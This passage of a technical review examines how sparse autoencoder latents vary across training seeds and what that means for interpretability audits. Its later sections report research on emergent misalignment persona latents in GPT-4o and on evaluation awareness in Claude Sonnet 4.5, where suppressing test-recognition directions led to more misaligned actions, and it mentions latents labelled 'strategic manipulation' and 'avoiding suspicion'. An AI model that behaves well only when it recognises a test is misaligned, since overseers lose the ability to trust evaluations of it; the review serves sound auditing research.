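The best evidence on how much non-recurring latents matter comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each on a billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents per SAE and 64 active per token. About 52% of latents were stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%). Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setup, so the exact shares are uncertain. More training did not remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. In other models and layers, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% in one wide SAE on Pythia.

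Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents contribute by silencing random samples of unstable and stable latents. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, and more of the stable ones fire very strongly. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers silenced four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still reduced the explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm.

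The descriptions of stable and unstable latents differed too. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the latents and kept the descriptions that accurately predicted when a latent would fire. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. The contrast is sharpest for the least stable latents. Among latents that reappeared in 5% to 10% of runs, the two words were about equally common, at roughly 21% each.

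These results are a good reason to look at stable latents first, but they are weaker evidence that unstable latents are unfaithful. GPT-2 reads text in pieces of words, so it has to represent spelling somehow, and a latent for "Tro" could accurately describe a small part of that. If each run filled its 1,600 or so unstable places at random from a longer list, a reappearance rate of 5% or less would require a list of at least 32,000 items, and there could plausibly be that many word fragments.

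Average prediction loss is also a poor measure of how important a rare latent is. If a latent fires once in a million tokens and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005. No test on ordinary text would detect that, even if the model did something dangerous on that token.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents, though they have no individual counterparts in other runs, have decoder directions concentrated in a part of activation space that is much the same in every run. The main directions of this region in one run account for the unstable latents of another run about as well as that run's own main directions do. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run also worked about as well on other runs. Pure noise would not produce these results. However, the region is large, with an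 effective dimension of about 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents, so runs can share it without sharing any particular concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic test to show how such a pattern can arise. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although runs agreed on the plane much better than chance. In this test, the unstable latents captured the plane but not the individual features. An unstable latent can be partly faithful in this sense, but presenting it as one of the model's features would be a mistake. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this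 way.

They also compared SAEs on the trained GPT-2 with SAEs on a randomly initialised copy, which helps to show how much agreement comes from the text and the SAE alone. On the random copy, the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable ones dominated across a wide range of similarity thresholds, although explanations could still score well. Much of the agreement on the trained model therefore depends on what the model learned. This is also the best evidence for using stability as a check, since a dictionary in which almost nothing recurs resembles one from a model that has learned nothing. It is weaker evidence about a single unstable latent in a mostly stable dictionary.

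### Several correct explanations of one network

Different runs may also lead to different accounts of a model because more than one account passes the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough for the researchers to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

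They found 85 parts of this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each part could be read as logic gates in 536 different ways that fitted the activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could be carrying them out. They found 159 mappings, covering both algorithms, in which interventions on the neurons always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. When they repeated the experiment with other small networks, none had just one circuit interpretation.

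No SAE was involved, and the network was the same throughout, so the disagreement can't come from a bad training run. It arises because too many explanations can pass the tests. If the same is true of language models, two SAE runs could support different accounts that each pass every test in use. A latent missing from another run would then not have to be an artefact, but passing the tests would also not be enough to show that it is the model's own unit.

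These networks are tiny, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, as language models are trained. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They also point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. Having several explanations is more of a problem for someone who wants to know which computation the network performs.

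### Which claims need agreement

A direction claim does not need a second run, because a researcher can test it with one dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the matching behaviour, and whether its effects stay within the concept. In the rotated plane, latents from both runs could have real effects on the model, and neither result would cast doubt on the other. A missing counterpart is a reason to test a latent more carefully, because unmatched latents are weaker on average, but a clear intervention result outweighs the missing match.

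An identity claim does need agreement between runs, because it is a claim that one description is the model's own. If an equally good run divides the same activity differently, the researcher needs a reason to prefer the first division, and the SAE does not provide one. However, the individual latents do not have to match. Two runs whose axes are rotated relative to each other have different latents but span the same plane, so they support the claim that the model represents hue in that plane, but not the claim that it has a unit for orange. Runs that combine colours and shapes differently might still agree once their latents are broken into parts.

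Matching decoder directions is not enough to test for agreement at these levels, because latents that belong to the same shape often point in quite different directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents for colours, days and temperature, decoder cosines failed to separate the three concepts, while measures of which latents fire together did much better. A researcher could group the latents in each run by co-firing and then compare the spaces that the groups span. However, Bhalla and colleagues warn that such grouping is unreliable with current SAEs, so disagreement between runs could come from the grouping rather than the model.

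Inventory claims most need agreement between runs. An unmatched latent that proves faithful supports a direction claim, but it also shows that the other run's inventory is incomplete, unless that run represents the same thing with a different set of latents. Any claim that a feature is absent must distinguish these cases, which a low reappearance rate alone can't do. Adding the unmatched latent to the other SAE, as Leask and colleagues did with SAEs of different sizes, would show whether it supplies information that the other SAE lacks.

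## Training dictionaries to be more consistent, and the cost

Identity and inventory claims need more agreement between runs than ordinary SAEs usually provide, so several groups have changed the training to increase it. Such a change can raise the consistency score by removing something that made the runs diverge, such as surplus latents. It can also raise the score by restricting the solutions available to every run, in which case the runs may agree on the wrong latents.

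### Choosing sparsity and architecture

The simplest approach is to choose among existing settings using PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity of matched latents. Song and colleagues found that SAE variants with similar reconstruction could differ a lot in PW-MCC. They saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and PW-MCC, but don't rule one out in other settings. Gerasimov and colleagues did find a trade-off when they compared SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. "Stable" and "unstable" keep the earlier 95% and 5% cut-offs.

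| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

Raising k in a TopK SAE improved reconstruction but reduced the number of stable latents. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, improved stability but made reconstruction somewhat worse. JumpReLU avoided most of this trade-off. It reconstructed as well as TopK with k = 80 and had a third as many unstable latents, but it used 93 latents per token instead of 80.

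ReLU's first place for stability agrees with Paulo and Belrose's ranking on GPT-2, not with Song and colleagues' on Pythia.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a smaller k reduces the number of near-equivalent solutions that training runs can reach. This may help, but too small a k can also make every run merge the same features. Song and colleagues therefore advise setting k at 1.2 to 1.5 times one's best guess, but on Pythia, choosing k by PW-MCC alone would have led to a smaller value instead.

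### Penalising and aligning the weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss:

λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

W_enc and W_dec hold the encoder and decoder directions. In the language model SAEs, every decoder direction has length 1, so the penalty can only shrink the encoder. If a latent contributes too little to the reconstruction to offset its penalty, its encoder weights shrink to zero.

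They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Among live latents, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

The choice of measure mattered even more on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The penalty raised the strict share among live latents from 1.7% to 22.5%, but the share of all latents with a decoder match above 0.7 fell from 48% to 43%.

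The steering success rate also rose, from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. To measure this, Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live latents from each SAE, added each one's decoder direction to the model's activations on three prompts, and had a language model judge whether the output had changed in relation to the latent's description. Interpretability scores were about the same. However, these figures exclude latents without a valid explanation, and the penalised SAE's sample had 115 of those while the other had none. If none of the 115 could steer the model, the penalised SAE's rate would be 8.0%. Applied to the whole dictionaries, these rates imply that about 1,000 latents could steer the model on a given prompt without the penalty and about 140 with it, though many of the 1,000 may be near-duplicates.

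The penalty may well remove a cause of disagreement, because surplus latents give runs more ways to differ. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar latents. They left that comparison to future work. If they are right, a researcher could get the same consistency by training a smaller SAE, though smaller dictionaries tend to have gaps.

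*Aligned Training* (2026) tries to repair weak latents instead of removing them. It measures each latent's alignment score, the inner product of its encoder and decoder directions. In ordinary SAEs, many latents score close to 1, but a substantial fraction score close to 0, meaning the direction that makes the latent fire is almost unrelated to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. These low-scoring latents tend to be uninterpretable.

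The method rewrites the SAE's weights so that every latent's alignment score, the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors, is exactly 1. The paper reports better agreement across seeds, almost no dead latents and better reconstruction, on several models and dictionary sizes. If the misaligned latents are failures of training, this removes a cause of disagreement without worsening reconstruction. However, the constraint still allows the two vectors to point in very different directions. An encoder vector of length 10 and a decoder vector of length 1 can have a cosine of only 0.1 and still give an inner product of 1.

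### Restricting where latents can point

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. The ordinary TopK SAEs they trained on the image model DINOv2 had an average matched cosine of about 0.5 across four seeds. In one example, the second most important latent for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in another. They report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, which reconstruct less well than SAEs. They also report that the relaxed version reconstructs as well as standard SAEs.

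This method raises agreement by limiting the directions a dictionary can learn, and the limit can exclude the right one. Suppose two features point along perpendicular axes, and every activation contains both, each with a strength of 1 or 2. The data points are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The first feature's direction is (1, 0), but the average of these points that is closest in direction is (2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with it. Every run could learn (2, 1), and the runs would agree perfectly even though none had recovered the feature. The relaxed version could get closer. The problem should be milder for real features, which are absent from most inputs, but an average of inputs that contain a feature still includes some of whatever else those inputs contain.

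Fel and colleagues therefore needed evidence other than stability. They tested whether the dictionaries could recover directions that the image models use for classification and separate the parts of artificially mixed images. The relaxed SAEs did well on both tests. But the method may not work as well on text. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on language model activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

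### Coupling the runs and ordering the latents

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to build agreement into training. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained several SAEs in parallel and encouraged them to learn similar latents. They had found that latents learned by several SAEs were more likely to correspond to features of the input. On synthetic data, where they could check this directly, the method helped SAEs learn the true features. It also improved reconstruction loss by up to 21% on GPT-2 Small.

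These results suggest that the coupling does more than force agreement. But once SAEs have been trained to resemble each other, a high PW-MCC between them mostly shows that the training worked. A fairer test would be to train two groups of coupled SAEs independently and compare dictionaries across groups.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, gave the latents a fixed order. During training, the SAE must reconstruct the input using only the latents before a randomly chosen cutoff. Early latents are included most often, so the SAE does best by putting its most useful latents first. They prove that if the spark condition holds and the features differ in frequency, the best solution contains the true features in order of frequency.

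The proof uses the older uniqueness theorem to show that the dictionary is unique up to order and scale, and the new loss then determines the order. PW-MCC doesn't depend on the order of the latents, so determining it can't raise the score. Any gain must come from changes the loss makes to the latents themselves.

In a test with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true features and 0.66 with each other. If two runs each have a cosine of 0.81 with the true features and their errors are unrelated, their expected cosine with each other is about 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66. The ordered SAEs therefore agreed about as much as accurate but imperfect recovery would produce. Ordinary TopK SAEs averaged 0.48 with the true features and 0.57 with each other. Unrelated errors would not make runs agree more with each other than with the true features, so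 these runs probably shared errors. For example, each run might have given several latents to the same common feature, and only one of those can be paired with the true feature.

The gain in consistency did not appear in every test. In a second synthetic test, based on Song and colleagues' set-up, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the alternatives and reconstructed less well. On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 latents, they were less consistent overall than Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested groups impose a looser order. Only the early latents in the order were more consistent, and the advantage over one type of Matryoshka SAE disappeared between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Wang and colleagues also froze the latents one after another during training in the first synthetic test but not on Gemma, which may explain part of the difference.

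### Changing the training text or the loss

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that SAEs trained with different seeds disagree more when they learn from text that the language model handles poorly. They had each model generate about 100 million tokens from an empty prompt and trained TopK SAEs on its activations for that text. They then counted the latents that had a decoder match above 0.7 in an SAE trained with a second seed.

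The first comparison was with instruction data, which consists of tasks and answers and differs from the Pythia models' training data. For Pythia 2.8B, dictionaries trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their latents across runs, compared with 13% to 22% for those trained on three instruction datasets. Training on text generated by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, so the advantage doesn't come from generated text in general. For Pythia 1.4B, two of the instruction datasets matched the model's own text at about 71%.

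Web text did at least as well in most cases:

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| LLaMA 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| LLaMA 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

For every model, at least one web dataset did better than the model's own text. Cho and colleagues conclude that web data is varied enough to cover what these models have learned, and that text beyond the range of the generated data does no harm. This is plausible, but it means that unfamiliar text explains little of the disagreement between SAEs trained on web data, as most SAEs are. Each figure also comes from a single pair of seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

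Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss instead. The usual squared error is dominated by directions along which the activations vary a lot. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie in the other directions, where the loss gives them little guidance. If r is the reconstruction error and Σ the covariance of the activations, the modified loss is

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

With α = 0, this is the usual loss. As α approaches 1, errors in low-variance directions count for more. Instability fell as α rose, which fits the idea that weak guidance is one cause of disagreement. Explained variance got substantially worse, as expected, because it is based on squared error, which the new loss no longer minimises. The effect on the language model's predictions would be a fairer measure of how much worse the dictionaries got.

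### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary out of several finished ones:

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in seed.
2. Go through all their latents and add each one to a pool, unless its cosine with a latent already there is at least 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each latent in the pool reappears across the runs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappear most often.
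5. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The result had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and almost the same explained variance. An SAE built from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

Results on SAEBench, the test suite that Chanin examined, were mixed. The pooled SAE's score rose from 0.656 to 0.673 on sparse probing and from 0.818 to 0.850 on automated interpretability. Its score fell from 0.269 to 0.258 on Spurious Correlation Removal and from 0.107 to 0.090 on Targeted Probe Perturbation, the two metrics that Chanin advises against using. All four differences are small enough that noise could explain much of them.

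Pooling reduces dependence on any one seed, but it doesn't change what makes single runs differ. Gerasimov and colleagues say their result doesn't show that a single training run could be this stable without reconstructing less accurately. Selecting latents from the pool also can't remove errors that every run makes, such as absorption, because latents with those errors would rank near the top.

The brief training at the end partly undid the selection. In one case, every selected latent had a reappearance rate of about 0.3 or higher, but some fell below that once training resumed. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction, not just artefacts.

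### When agreement becomes the target

Once researchers select methods by PW-MCC, they will favour anything that raises it, including changes that make the latents worse. They would easily spot a frozen random decoder, but not a mild constraint that slightly distorts every latent in the same way.

PW-MCC can also rise without the latents getting any better. In one simulation, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 true features. They divided the features into groups and drew each input from a single group. Going from one group to 100 raised PW-MCC from 0.62 to 0.67, while the match with the true features stayed at about 0.74.

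The best safeguard is to test a new method on synthetic data with known features and report how well its latents match those features, alongside how well they agree between runs. A method that improves only agreement between runs has not made the latents more accurate. But the synthetic data should break some of the method's assumptions. For example, archetypal SAEs need a test in which some features never appear alone, and ordered SAEs need one in which many features are equally common.

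Synthetic data can't show whether a constraint suits a real language model, so researchers also need to run interventions. They could remove latents one at a time from the constrained and unconstrained SAEs and compare the effects on the model's output. The samples should include latents without a usable explanation, because leaving them out can make a method look better, as may have happened in the weight penalty experiment.

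Researchers can also check a method on held-out tasks, which play no part in choosing it. Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on SAE activations for tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. SAEs trained on the model's own text did better on these tasks than those trained on web text, even though they were mostly less consistent. Choosing the training text by consistency alone would therefore have led to worse performance.

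Another good control is a randomly initialised language model, on which ordinary SAEs have few stable latents. If a new method also produced high agreement on this model, most of that agreement would have to come from the text and the method.

### Rare features and computing cost

Several of these methods are likely to lose rare features first. The weight penalty removes latents that contribute little to the average reconstruction, including rare ones. Pooling keeps the latents that recur most, which also fire more often on average. Ordering puts rare features towards the end of the list, where agreement was weakest. Text that a model writes from an empty prompt may contain few examples of it responding to unusual requests.

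This loss can raise PW-MCC. In Song and colleagues' best TopK SAE on Pythia, the rarest sixth of the latents had an average cosine of 0.73, against 0.84 for the largest group of more common ones. Replacing the rarest sixth with more latents like those in the largest group would have raised PW-MCC by about 0.02. Song and colleagues warn about this bias towards frequent patterns.

Reporting consistency by frequency helps, but it covers only the latents that remain. To measure the loss, a researcher could list some rare concepts in advance, collect text that contains them, and check whether each dictionary has a latent for each concept before and after the change. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a method by Chen and colleagues that gives groups of latents different target frequencies, which might reserve some latents for rare features.

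Most of the changes to the loss or the weights probably add little compute to a single run. The extra compute comes from the additional seeds needed to choose a setting or check that a method works. Song and colleagues give an upper limit of two GPU-days per SAE, so comparing six values of k with three seeds each would take 18 runs, or up to 36 GPU-days. Their full comparison on Pythia took 126 runs, covering seven variants at six settings with three seeds each.

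The final training step in pooling uses two million tokens, only 0.2% of the billion that Gerasimov and colleagues used for each source SAE. Most of the compute goes into training the source SAEs. The full experiment had 96 of them, but pools of four or ten already gave a dictionary made up mostly of latents that recur often. Even these smaller pools take four to ten times as much compute as an ordinary SAE.

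## Audits that rest on one latent found in one dictionary

An auditor will more often have one dictionary than a pool of them, and the audit may come down to a single latent in it. Suppose the auditor wants to know how a model handles some concept C, such as harmful requests. The usual argument has four steps:

1. This latent fires on C.
2. Changing the latent changes the model's behaviour.
3. Therefore the latent is the model's representation of C.
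4. Therefore watching the latent detects C, and suppressing it removes C.

### Where seed variance enters the argument

An auditor can use one dictionary to test whether the latent fires on harmful requests and whether it affects the model's behaviour. The first test is to run the model on harmful and harmless requests and compare the latent's activations. The second is to remove or amplify the latent's contribution and see whether the behaviour changes. Both findings are about a direction in the model's activation space, so training another SAE can't undo them.

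Calling the latent the model's representation of C is an identity claim, which needs stronger evidence than audits usually provide. In an example from Freiesleben that Ronge and colleagues quote, a part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. An audit typically shows only that the latent fires on most of the examples the auditor tried and that forcing it to a high value shifts the output. Several different latents could meet that weaker standard, including two narrower ones from a dictionary trained with a second seed that together do equally well.

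Whether suppressing the latent removes C depends on how close its direction is to the one the model uses. If the cosine between them is 0.7, deleting everything along the latent's direction still leaves √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of the model's signal. At a cosine of 0.95, it leaves 31%. If two seeds give latents for C with a cosine of 0.7 between them, the latents match by the usual threshold. But suppressing one leaves most of the other in place, and at most one of them can be the direction the model uses.

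A latent can also miss instances of C. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave a language model 15 snippets of text on which a latent fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Bad imitations don't explain the misses, since human raters judged 79% of a sample of missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real texts on which the latent had fired.

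Only about 6% of the well-explained latents were this unreliable. But the test excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets from two million tokens, and latents for rare dangerous behaviour may well be among them. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. A second seed could fill some of the gaps, because another run may divide the concept differently and catch what the first latent misses. It won't fill gaps that the training loss produces in every run, which probably include those caused by absorption.

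### Choosing one latent from millions

The auditor also chooses the latent, usually by picking the one that looks best, and this inflates its apparent fit. Suppose there are 20 test requests, half of them harmful, and each latent fires on each request at random with probability ½. Any one latent has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, of firing on all ten harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. In a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, about two would do so by luck, and on new requests these would be right half the time. Real latents fire much less often, so pure luck is a smaller problem. But they also respond to length, layout and topic, any of which can differ between small sets of harmful and harmless requests.

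Interventions have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 candidate latents each raise a misalignment score by 2 points, and the test measures this with a standard error of 3 points. The largest of 1,000 random errors is typically about 3.2 standard errors, so the best candidate would appear to raise the score by nearly 12 points. A second test of that latent would show an increase of about 2 points on average.

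The remedy is to choose the latent on one set of prompts and report its performance on another. Retraining the SAE doesn't solve the same problem. If a latent performs well because all of the harmful test requests happen to be long, another run may well contain a matching latent that responds to length, and it will perform just as well on the same prompts.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

SAE audits have succeeded at least once where the answer was known. In an auditing game that Anthropic researchers described in 2025, teams had to work out a language model's hidden objective. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the problematic behaviour and trace it to the training data. Anyone can read the training data without an SAE, so it matters little for that conclusion whether another seed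 would have produced the latents that led the teams there.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of a known behaviour called emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice about a single subject such as car maintenance, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of its original training data.

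"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" measured how much each latent's activation on 44 prompts rose after fine-tuning, averaged the increase over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest averages. It then steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, limiting the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. The strongest is latent #10, the "toxic persona" latent, which fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction makes the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it makes the misaligned versions behave better.

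The ranking and the steering used the same 44 prompts, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, #10 and three latents related to sarcasm were still in the top 100. #10 also became more active in models trained on as little as 5% bad data. These models weren't used in the ranking, and they still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Models trained on larger shares of bad data did become misaligned, so the rise in #10 was an early warning.

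The paper's own results are a good reason not to treat #10 as the model's representation of misalignment. Steering with #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a latent for satire could produce those errors. The paper also tested whether GPT-4o would confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering with #10 did not increase this kind of deception, but steering with a latent for deception did. Suppressing #10 would therefore address only part of what an auditor means by misalignment.

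The main text reports no second seed for the SAE. The three seeds in some of its charts belong to the fine-tuned models, so they test whether the fine-tuning has the same effect each time. But several pieces of evidence don't depend on the SAE. Graders measured the misalignment from the model's answers alone. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Soligo and colleagues, whose work the paper describes, found a similar direction in another model without an SAE, by taking the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding that vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models more aligned.

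This is good evidence that a direction can control emergent misalignment, but much weaker evidence that latent #10 is the right unit. The decoder directions of the ten strongest latents are more similar to each other than those of random latents, but still clearly different, and all ten latents can steer the model. A dictionary trained with another seed could plausibly divide the same region differently.

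### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an audit of whether the model might behave well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic believed this was the first such investigation of a frontier model before release. It trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from late in training, then compared how strongly its latents activated in an early snapshot and in the final model. On prompts that tempt the model into misconduct, latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those whose activation grew most.

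Anthropic then steered the model away from four of these latents, from six others, and from four vectors made without an SAE. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 prompts and remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Steering away from some of them also led to misaligned actions, on at most 8–9% of prompts, which is below the rate of about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Steering with ten random latents from the same SAE at the same strength led to no misaligned actions.

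The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, and Anthropic tuned the steering strength to get the largest effect that didn't garble the output. If every direction had a true rate of 3%, the highest of the 14 counts would typically be about 6 in 100 prompts. Most of the measured rates were between 0 and 5%. In a second experiment, in which another AI system held long conversations with the model, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and so did suppressing the vector that contrasts fictional with real scenarios. On a separate set of prompts about financial crimes, none of the directions led to a misaligned action.

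The interpretability section reports no second seed for the SAE, but its main conclusion does not rest on the SAE alone. The contrast vectors do not depend on the dictionary. Another method exaggerates the difference between the new model's predictions and an older model's, and the exaggerated model remarked on being tested even more often. The latents and the vectors are partly dependent, because Anthropic found some of the six additional latents by looking for decoder directions close to the vectors. Even so, a different seed would probably not overturn the claim that recognising a test contributes to the model's good behaviour in some of these scenarios.

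The meaning of the latents is less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine recognition of tests with a representation of good conduct, although the labels and the wording of the prompts make this less likely. If so, suppressing the direction would increase misconduct even if the model's awareness of the test did not affect its conduct. A matching latent in a second dictionary would not settle this, because that latent could combine the same two things.

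The latents would also have made poor monitors. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot and looked at those that did not mention a test. The latents' activations predicted which of these were misaligned only slightly better than chance. A latent can therefore clearly affect behaviour and still be of little use to an auditor for detecting misaligned responses.

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs in this way. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic also used an SAE in examining Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (2026). An outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists latents from that SAE with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The last label describes the texts on which a latent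 fires, which is not enough to conclude that the model has a concept of guilt.

### Repeating the latent or repeating the conclusion

In both of the larger audits, the conclusion about the model has more support than the particular latents. Replicating a latent means finding one in another dictionary that has nearly the same direction, fires on the same texts and has the same effect. The conclusion can be tested separately, by repeating the whole procedure with another dictionary, including the search for latents, and checking whether it gives the same answer about the model.

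A latent and the findings based on it can replicate independently. A second SAE for GPT-4o might have no counterpart to #10 but have one latent for fictional villains and another for abusive speech. If fine-tuning on bad advice made both more active, and both could steer the model, the explanation in terms of personas would still hold. Latent #10 might also reappear in every dictionary but not become more active in the next model that someone makes misaligned, so it would give no early warning of that misalignment.

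*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how far conclusions hold when the dictionary changes. The study tested whether a model's written reasoning draws on the same internal concepts as its direct answers. The model answered each question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. In both cases, the same SAE encoded the model's activations at the point of the answer. An overlap score measured how many of the active latents the two cases shared. A causal score measured how much removing the shared latents lowered the probability of the direct answer.

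They then repeated the analysis with SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents, and checked whether the same questions got high scores. The table gives the range of correlations between the original SAE and the alternatives across four sets of questions. The overlap score is the number of latents active in both cases divided by the number active in either.

| Model | Correlation of causal scores | Correlation of overlap scores |
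|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.41 to 0.67 |

The causal scores mostly agreed more closely between SAEs than the overlap scores did. The difference is large for Qwen3-1.7B, where two SAEs could disagree about which questions had the most overlap and still agree about where the shared latents mattered. The exception is Gemma-2-9B on school-level maths problems, where the overlap scores agreed at least as well as the causal ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the causal score reflects the model's reasoning rather than quirks of the SAE.

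This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that conclusions survive a change of seed. The SAEs differ in width and sparsity, and the Gemma ones come from Gemma Scope, where every SAE started from the same seed. The causal score also measures the effect of removing many latents at once. In one test on Qwen3-8B, removing the shared latents had 96% of the effect of removing every latent that was active for the direct answer. Any SAE that reconstructs the activations well would probably give a similar result when so much of its reconstruction is removed, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an audit that rests on one latent.

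### A check that an auditor could run

Nobody has to guess whether a particular finding depends on the seed. An auditor with access to the model's activations could check it as follows:

1. Write down the claim and what would count as success, and keep some of the prompts for the final test.
2. Train two or three more SAEs that differ from the first only in seed.
3. Find the latent in each new dictionary whose decoder direction is closest to the original's, and compare when the two fire on fresh text.
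4. Repeat the intervention with each match at the same strength, and with random latents as a control.
5. Run the original search again in each new dictionary, as if the first latent were unknown.
6. Run the same tests with a method that needs no SAE.

The simplest method for the last step is a difference of means. The auditor collects examples with and without C and computes

v = (average activation with C) − (average activation without C)

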